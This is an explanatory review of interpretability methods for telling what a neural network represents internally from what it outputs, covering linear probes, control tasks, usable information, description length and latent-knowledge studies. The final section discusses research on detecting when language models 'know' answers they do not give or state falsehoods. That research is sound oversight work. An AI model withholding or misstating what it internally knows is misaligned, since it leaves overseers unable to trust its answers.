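# Interpretability methods for separating what a neural network represents from what it outputs

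## What it means for a network to represent something it does not say

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs, by examining the numbers inside a network as well as its answers. A language model, which is a network that predicts how a text continues, can give a wrong answer while a simple classifier that sees only the model's internal numbers gets the right one. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), the task was to label queries by the capabilities they require. The classifier was right and the model's written answer wrong on 29.6% of queries, while the reverse happened on 3.6%.

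This matters because people mostly judge AI systems by their answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical outputs can run very different computations, and that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. If a model fails every question on some dangerous subject, its developer would want to know whether it has learned nothing about the subject or carries information that a different prompt or a little more training would bring out. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a network uses whatever a classifier can detect in it, since a classifier can also pick up information that plays no part in anything the network does.

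### The parts of a network

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. These lists then go through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called a hidden state or activation. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

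Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this process that much later work relies on. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

new state = old state + attention update + MLP update

The attention part moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the state at each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix of learned numbers, and "writes to" it when it adds its output back in.

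A layer's matrix can give weight to some directions in the stream and none to others, so different layers can pass different information through the same list of numbers without interfering. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Information can therefore remain in a hidden state for many layers without affecting the next word. A single entry in the list need not mean anything by itself, so researchers usually look for a concept along a direction, which is a weighted sum of entries. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

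At the top of the stack sits the readout, or unembedding, a final matrix with one row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. Each row, multiplied by the last hidden state, gives that word's score, its logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the system then either takes the top-scoring word or draws one at random. For a question with two candidate answers, what counts is the logit margin, the score of one minus the score of the other. Leaving aside a rescaling step:

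margin = (YES row − NO row) · last hidden state

A positive margin means YES. The last hidden state can affect the choice between those two words only through this number, however much information it contains.

The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights. They start at random values, and training on a very large amount of text repeatedly adjusts them so that the network assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to repeat a measurement at successive stages of training.

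### Decodable, used and expressed

In this literature, a concept is a property of the input or the task that a researcher can label, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. To look for it inside a network, the researcher freezes the weights, collects hidden states and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from them. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries and compares it with a threshold. A concept is decodable if a probe of a stated kind predicts it better than suitable controls.

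Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random case where the concept holds gets a higher score than a random case where it does not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to all of them does not change it.

A network uses a concept if changing the concept's encoding inside the network changes what the network computes or outputs. Testing this causal claim requires an intervention, such as editing a hidden state in the middle of a run. A network expresses a concept if an observer can read it from the network's own answers.

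A toy example separates what a network represents from what it outputs. Suppose the last hidden state has just two entries, (h1, h2). h2 is +1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is not, with half the sentences of each kind, while h1 varies for unrelated reasons. What the network does with plurality then depends on the margin.

| Margin (YES minus NO) | Probe on the hidden state | Effect of flipping the sign of h2 | Top answer |
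|---|---|---|---|
| h2 | perfect | margin switches between 1 and −1 | always right |
| h2 + 5 | perfect | margin switches between 6 and 4 | always YES |
| h1 | perfect | none | varies with h1, whatever the subject |

If h2 did not depend on the concept either, this state would carry no information about the concept, and a probe would do no better than guessing, regardless of the readout.

When the margin is h1, the concept can be decoded from the hidden state, but the output does not use it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes the same situation in real language models. A probe learns its direction from the labels, while the readout can only use the difference between its two answer rows. If the hidden state separates the cases along some other direction, it contains the information but the answers do not show it. In the toy network, the two directions are at right angles. Further training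 could align them by changing the hidden state or the readout.

The entry h2 is unused only in the sense that it does not affect the scores of YES and NO. It might still raise or lower the scores of other words in the vocabulary. If the probe had found it at an earlier layer, a later layer might have used it.

The h2 + 5 case can be confusing because the concept changes the scores but not the top answer. The margin alone has an AUC of 1, yet the top answer is always YES, which is correct for exactly half the sentences. If YES and NO are the only candidates, the probability of YES is 99.8% for a plural subject and 98.2% for a singular one. Random sampling would produce NO about once in 400 tries for a plural subject and once in 56 for a singular one, so the concept would show up with enough samples even though it never shows in the top answer.

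*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses a similar example to make the point that information about the concept can be lost, but not added, when the network computes its scores from the last hidden state and its answer from the scores. With a margin of h2 + 5, the hidden state and the scores both determine whether the answer should be yes or no, but the top answer carries no information about it. With a margin of h1, the information is already lost when the network computes the scores. In both cases, a researcher who compares a probe with the model's answers finds that the probe is right and the model is often wrong. Telling the cases apart requires a second decoder that is given only the scores, and a fair comparison between it and the probe.

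A network can also express a concept without using the encoding that a probe found. Suppose h1 separately encoded the concept and the margin were equal to h1. The network's answers and a probe on h2 would both be correct, but flipping h2 would not change the answers.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that trained networks can encode information that their task does not require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in the sentence vectors of one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy was 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on ordinary mixed data. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. Because the experiment did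 not edit hidden states, it shows only that tense was unnecessary for the task, which is slightly weaker than showing that the networks did not use it.

The definition of decodable also includes the words "of a stated kind" because how well a probe recovers a concept can depend on the kind of probe. Suppose h1 and h2 are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is whether their signs match. A probe that compares a weighted sum of the two with a threshold can classify at most three of the four equally likely combinations correctly, but a probe that multiplies them is always right.

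### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have older terms for describing abilities that don't show in behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion, when tiredness or distraction can cause slips. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use students to illustrate how either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a competent student who panics fails. To avoid attributing human knowledge to software, they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard.

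They object that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, readily doubting a model's successes but seldom its failures. One of their examples comes from Hu and Frank, who tested models on pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. The question also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar, which is separate from keeping track of grammar. In another example, a network that refines its hidden state in repeated passes favoured the wrong completion of a sentence after a few passes and the right one after more, with no other change to the network.

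*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to these models at all, competence corresponds to the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text and performance to what it does when prompted. On that proposal, the h2 + 5 network counts as competent because its probabilities track the concept, although a constant bias towards YES hides this.

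The network with margin h1 is harder to classify. It contains information about the concept but cannot use it to answer, because none of the probabilities it assigns to YES or NO depend on the concept. It would count as competent if the "ideal conditions" included a new readout, but then a network would be competent at everything a probe can decode from it, including the tense that Ravichander and colleagues' networks had no reason to use. The distinction helps only if one says in advance which changes remove an obstacle and which supply a missing part. More computation at test time seems to remove an obstacle, while training a new classifier on the hidden states seems much more like supplying a missing part.

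### What "represents" requires

Researchers also disagree about when to say that a network represents something. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "represent" into three levels. They decline to rank the levels because each serves a different kind of research.

Under the most permissive definition, a state represents whatever it carries information about. This usage is common in machine learning, where "representation" often just means hidden state, and it suits mathematical work on what a layer preserves. But it also implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The definition also leaves no room for error. A detector that fires for both faces and electric sockets represents "face or socket", so it isn't wrong when it fires for a socket.

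On a stricter view, a network represents information only if it is relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use. The usual test is whether a simple probe can decode the information, because the next layer can probably extract whatever a weighted sum can. This view explains the purpose of layers, which is to make information usable. The signals leaving the retina already contain an object's identity, but in a form no simple decoder can read. Later processing cannot create information about the object that the eye did not pick up, but it can put the existing information into a usable form. Studies that claim only this much can define their claim precisely. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) says that a model "encodes" an answer about cause and effect when a probe recovers it and also recovers the opposite answer from a minimally altered version of the question, while control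 probes stay at chance.

Those who say a network represents something only if it makes causal use of it reply that a usable state may have no effect on the rest of the network. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a hidden state in which one part contains a good model of the world, but the rest of the network depends only on the other part. They add that there are so many simple maps from a large hidden state that one will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses it.

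Philosophers of cognitive science tend to require also that the state play the right role. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria: the state bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state can in principle get the property wrong. The third criterion is needed to explain mistakes. If a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because something inside it has marked "waltzes" as a verb, there must be a sense in which that marking is false. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires that the system's use of the information enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The behaviour need not be successful. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down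 reliably gets lost, but still has a map. Yetman holds that a looser standard would make the term "representation" empty, since every step between input and output would qualify.

One difficulty with the stricter views is that whether a network "uses" a hidden state depends on how the task is scored, as the h2 + 5 network shows. Setting h2 to zero leaves the network's top answer right half the time, as before, but raises its average log loss, which penalises a low probability on the correct answer, from 2.01 to 2.51. On Harding's criteria, the same hidden state would pass the test of use if the task is scored by log loss and fail it if the task is scored by the top answer.

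Causal evidence can also leave open what a state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a midbrain region that responds to small dark moving spots and drives the strike at prey. Neuroscientists have known about this effect for decades but still argue over what exactly the region represents and in what format. Similarly, changing a network's output by editing a hidden state doesn't establish what the state represents unless the output changes in the particular way the proposed concept predicts.

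## What a probe's accuracy shows

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a concept is decodable in the sense this literature needs. The probe's training data may have contained near-copies of the test items. The probe may also have memorised which words go with which label, or used information that a word count of the input would also reveal. Much of the work on probing tries to rule out these explanations, starting with how the researcher fits the probe.

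### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does this in the usual way. It runs each sentence through the frozen model and keeps the hidden state h at the last token, where the state can depend on the whole sentence. Each state comes with a label y, say 1 for grammatical and 0 for ungrammatical. The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

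p(y = 1) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the offset b that minimise

average of −log p(correct label) + α‖w‖²

The first term is the average log loss, and the second keeps the weights small. The researcher tries several values of α and chooses the one that does best on a development set, which is labelled data separate from the training and test sets.

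Keeping the weights small matters because hidden states have many entries. If a state has at least as many entries as there are examples, a weighted sum can almost always fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Accuracy on the training examples therefore shows very little, so researchers report accuracy on held-out examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 784 questions and 2,048 entries per state, so it compressed each state to the 16 directions along which the states varied most before fitting a probe.

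The held-out examples also have to differ in content from the training examples. Many datasets contain several versions of the same item, and a random split puts some in training and others in the test set. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples came in pairs with nearly identical content and opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, well below chance. When both members of each pair were kept in the same set, accuracy was 56% at that layer and about 88% at the best layer.

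Leakage more often makes a probe look better than it is. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used several written solutions to each problem. One difference it measured with its probe was 0.085 when solutions to the same problem could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.037 when they could not. Sometimes the split makes almost no difference, but a researcher has to run the grouped split to find out. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouped and ungrouped splits agreed to within 0.003 AUC for all five models.

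Test data can also leak in through the choice of layer. Researchers usually fit one probe per layer, and the best of many test scores is too high on average. If 32 probes guessed independently on 100 balanced test items, the best would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the real inflation is smaller, and researchers can easily avoid it by choosing the layer on the development set or fixing it in advance. *Represented but misread* (2026), which looks for information about who wrote a text, compares models at two thirds of their depth. It also holds out whole groups of texts from the same source and repeats the procedure with shuffled labels, which should give chance performance if nothing has leaked.

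Low scores can be wrong too. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* also describes a probe that scored at chance while the software was inserting the start-of-text marker twice. The score changed after the bug was fixed.

### Why the presence of information proves little

Even a carefully fitted probe faces a more basic objection, due to Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They take probing to be an attempt to estimate mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about a label T from seeing a hidden state R:

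I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The network computes R from the input sentence S and has no other source of information about that sentence. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then implies that I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), so no layer can hold more information about the concept than the input does.

Pimentel and colleagues then argue that the network's states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same states, which is very likely when states are long lists of real numbers, one could in principle recover the sentence from its states. This argument requires no experiment, and it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as its states are also unique.

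They also reject the common worry that a powerful probe might "learn the task" instead of revealing what is in the hidden state. H(T) minus any probe's average log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. To estimate mutual information, one should therefore use the best probe available, however complex.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, an early transformer language model, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT did better at labelling parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, the probe had 0.36 bits of uncertainty left with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. If BERT's states determine the word, they cannot contain less information than a fixed vector for that word. The probe had not learned to extract all of that information from limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded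 that researchers should try to measure how easy information is to extract.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that depends on who is decoding it. Its motivating example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the classical sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a reader who cannot decrypt them learns almost nothing.

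The definition starts with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach on Y when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that predictors in V be able to ignore X, so the difference is never negative. They also prove bounds on the error of estimating it from a finite sample, which loosen as V gets richer.

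The previous section's example, in which a probe must tell whether the signs of h1 and h2 match, is known as the XOR problem. It shows how much the choice of probe family matters. For a linear probe to get both matching cases right, w1 + w2 + b and −w1 − w2 + b must both be positive, and adding them gives 2b > 0. To get both mismatched cases right, w1 − w2 + b and −w1 + w2 + b must both be negative, which gives 2b < 0. No value of b satisfies both inequalities, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

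In terms of log loss the linear probe does even worse. The best a logistic regression can do is to set both weights to zero and give every case a probability of one half, so its usable information is 0 bits. A probe with one hidden layer of two units can compute

max(0, h1 + h2) + max(0, −h1 − h2) = |h1 + h2|

which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't. A threshold of 1 then classifies all four cases correctly, and the usable information is the full 1 bit.

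If the network's next layer computes |h1 + h2| and adds it to the residual stream, the mutual information stays at 1 bit, but the information available to a linear probe rises from 0 to 1 bit. The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information, because computation can create it, just as decrypting a message does. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a layer makes a concept explicit, namely that the layer increases the usable information about that concept. The amount of usable information in a hidden state therefore depends on the choice of V.

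### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a practical test of how much a probe can do by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech out of 45. If "dog" got the label "adverb", every "dog" in the data was labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word from its hidden state and memorising the label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

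The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

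The hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 on the random one, so the small gain could easily come from memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which disables random parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to limit its capacity, did not reliably help.

Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer does not necessarily represent parts of speech better. The probe may be more accurate there because the layer makes individual words easier to identify, and most words have a usual part of speech.

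Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. This method scored 74.48% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective one tested, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. Selectivity shows how much a probe could have memorised, not how much of its accuracy on the real task came from memorising.

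Even a highly selective probe may detect only something that correlates with the property. If toxic prompts in a dataset were longer than harmless ones, a probe that detected only length could be highly selective, since length doesn't help predict random labels. Barez and colleagues therefore claim more than the control supports when they write that high selectivity indicates that the hidden state genuinely encodes the property.

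Researchers therefore design controls for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into a run that answers directly. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

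Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, replaced random labels with an alternative set of rules. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid, showing it the first and last positions but none of the ones in between, and then probed for the missing ones. Write acc(A, B) for a probe's accuracy when the model learned from programs that follow rules A and the probe has to predict positions under rules B. Jin and Rinard want to know whether acc(real, real) exceeds acc(other, real), which is the part of the accuracy due to what the model learned. Measuring this directly would require training a second model. But if the alternative rules are easy enough that acc(real, other) ≥ acc(other, real), it is sufficient to show that

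acc(real, real) > acc(real, other)

and this only requires training a second probe. They found that the model had learned to represent the hidden positions. The method needs a good argument that the alternative rules really are that easy, and it is hard to apply to ordinary text, where it's unclear what language would look like if "dog" were a verb.

### Counting the cost of learning

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) use a single number to measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the total has to include the bits needed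 to get it to him.

One solution, the online code, avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob train identical probes on those labels, and she uses her probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has the full set. The total message is short if the probe predicts well after few examples. A second method, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The two methods gave similar results.

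Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). Description length, measured with a variational code, gave the opposite ranking, with 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these embeddings gave the wrong ranking in eight, while description length never did.

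Description length still depends on how the researcher designs and trains the probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) keeps accuracy and complexity separate and examines the trade-off between them, because a researcher can game a score based on only one.

### Untrained networks and text-only baselines

Another way to check a probe is to keep the labels, which a control task changes, and replace the probe's input. The simplest replacement is the output of an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through a recurrent network with random weights, and a linear probe on the result labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. The gap was larger for finding which word each word depends on grammatically, where accuracy was 79.9% on the random network, 84.5% on the trained second layer and 89.7% on the trained first layer.

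Voita and Titov's measure separates trained from random layers more clearly, but the random layers still do surprisingly well. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the variational code was 483 kilobits long for word embeddings alone, 273 for the first random layer above them and 209 for the first trained layer. Random mixing of neighbouring words produced about three quarters of the reduction from the embeddings to the trained layer. A researcher who compared the trained layer only with chance would have credited the whole reduction to training.

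The other common baseline doesn't use the network at all. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) predict whether a prompt is unsafe. For comparison, the paper fits the same kind of logistic regression to word counts, with more weight on rare words. It also tries word pairs, short character strings and prompt length alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label, and it reports the probe's margin over the stronger of the two.

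The text contains all the information in the hidden states, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier would match the probe. The margin measures information that the network's processing has made usable and that a simple classifier cannot extract from the same text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a formal version of this measure, the information usable beyond what another variable already provides.

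A more demanding baseline is a different model that reads the same prompts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probed a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which of several types of response it would give. Balanced accuracy peaked at 86.6%. The same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had not written any of the responses, reached 72%. Much of what the first probe detected was therefore a property of the prompts, such as their ambiguity. The remaining 14 points are better evidence about the large model, although that model may just represent the prompts in more detail.

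When testing whether a network represents something it does not output, the most relevant baseline is a predictor that uses the network's own output. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe on a model's hidden states to predict when the model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions. The probe scored about 0.76, well above text-based predictors. But a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's output, meaning how evenly the model spreads probability over possible continuations, scored 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.074 to 0.141, so the experiment did not establish whether the hidden states offered any predictive information that the output probabilities lacked.

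None of these baselines guarantees that the probe has found the intended concept. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human grades, the probes scored 0.141 above the baseline on new texts from the collections used in training, but only 0.043 above it on texts from other collections. The study suggests that the probes had learned which languages and topics went with high grades.

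### Properties the task did not need

Even when a probe has found the right concept and beats every baseline, the network may not need that concept. Ravichander and colleagues decoded tense from networks that did not need it. When they trained the word vectors from scratch instead of starting from pretrained ones, the probe's accuracy dropped, but in one typical network it was still 63.1% with past-tense training data and 63.8% with ordinary data, compared with 50% for guessing.

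They then built a controlled task in which a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe still detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy considerably above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

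Current language models have much larger hidden states, and they show a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed internal features of a small Google model that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the model's choice of next word. The probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables among the field's unsolved problems.

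### Linear or non-linear probes

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that linear probes are easy to train, easy to compare across layers, and hard to confuse with a network that solves the task by itself. If a probe can approximate any function, a positive result may reflect the probe's power rather than the hidden state. The choice of probe often has little effect on the conclusions. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), for example, non-linear probes scored higher, but the conclusions stayed the same.

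*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) tests probes on networks that model atoms and materials, after subtracting from the networks' states everything that a linear function of chemical composition could predict. The probes' target was average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained none of the variation, as expected, while a non-linear probe based on decision trees explained between 68% and 95%. The paper calls this inflation and recommends linear probes. But the decision trees were detecting non-linear traces of composition that the subtraction had left in the states. Their result correctly shows that the information was still there, although it is a misleading measure of what a linear reader could use.

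Linear probes can miss information that a network represents, because networks do not encode everything linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe divides this circle with a straight line, which can separate the weekend from the other days but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes, but they found that their simplest probe could not extract some information about sentence structure in ELMo, and accepted that a non-linear probe might be the better choice in such cases.

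A non-linear probe can also check a negative result from a linear one. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that linear probes recovered little about spatial relations from the text side of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. A probe with two hidden layers raised the score at one early layer from 0.045 to 0.214, but no layer reached the 0.359 of a simple word-count baseline. This makes it much less likely that CLIP's text side encoded the relations in a non-linear form that the linear probes missed.

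A linear probe can have low accuracy because its labels don't match the concept that the network encodes linearly. Lee and colleagues recount experiments on a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence of a non-linear encoding. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were trained to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This is the XOR problem again, because a piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. The network did encode the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square, which the researchers had not at first thought to label.

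## Testing whether language models know answers they do not give

Many probing studies look for correctness, meaning whether a statement is true or whether the answer a model has just given is right. If a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones while the model itself answers wrongly, the model arguably knows something it does not tell. The strength of that claim depends largely on what the researcher compares the probe with. The simplest comparison is with the model's written answer, but the scores used to choose that answer often contain much more information.

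### Looking for truth in hidden states

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Servedio et al. (2025) later objected that studies of this kind often used synthetic statements, so their results may not carry over to text that a model writes itself. Training such a classifier also requires someone who already knows which statements are true, and nobody knows this in the cases that worry people most.

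A few months earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". One of the two is true, but the method has no information about which. They collected a hidden state for each text, then subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the last word alone would no longer separate the two groups. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

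(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of the two opposite answers add up to 1. A useless probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 also meets this condition, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The loss does not show which group of texts is true, so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

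Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.8% for the models' ordinary answers. But the models tended to favour one answer regardless of the question. When Burns and colleagues moved the threshold so that the models gave each answer to half the questions, the accuracy of the ordinary answers rose to 67.2%. More than half of CCS's apparent advantage therefore came from a badly placed threshold. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

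"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also reports a test in which prompts began with incorrectly answered questions, to mislead the models. Most models resisted this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, even with the adjusted threshold. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search (CCS), which reads answers from the hidden states, went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model. This is better evidence than the averages that hidden states and answers can differ, although it comes from one model.

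Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that nothing in the CCS loss is specific to truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, for example whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h satisfies

p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − h = 0

and one of its two probabilities is always 0, so both terms of the loss vanish. The proof establishes that a perfect probe exists for every such property. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and training may never find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

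Researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two standard methods for finding groups in unlabelled data then scored 50%, or chance, at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The two standard methods had learned to detect which word was added, and so had CCS from many of its random starting points. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and the methods learned to detect her stated opinion.

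Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS implicitly assumes truth is the most prominent difference left after the subtraction has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". The consistency loss may contribute little even when the method works. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, using the direction along which the paired states differed most did about 97% as well as CCS.

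These results do not show that the information was missing. In the banana experiment, the states still separated by sentiment, though less prominently. Without labels, however, a researcher cannot tell whether a probe has found what the model represents as true or what it represents as Alice's belief.

### Ranking a thousand possible answers

Most later studies returned to using labeled data. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect a model's errors from its hidden states at the tokens that contain the exact answer. These probes outperformed existing detectors, but they generalized only between tasks that require similar skills. This finding conflicts with Burns and colleagues' suggestion that models might have a single representation of truth that applies to every task.

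Detecting a model's errors from its hidden states does not show that the model knows the right answers. A hidden state might show that the model is unsure, and unsure answers are more often wrong, but a model can be unsure without knowing the right answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. When a false answer draws on real associations with the subject, its hidden states largely overlap with those of true answers, and standard detectors fail.

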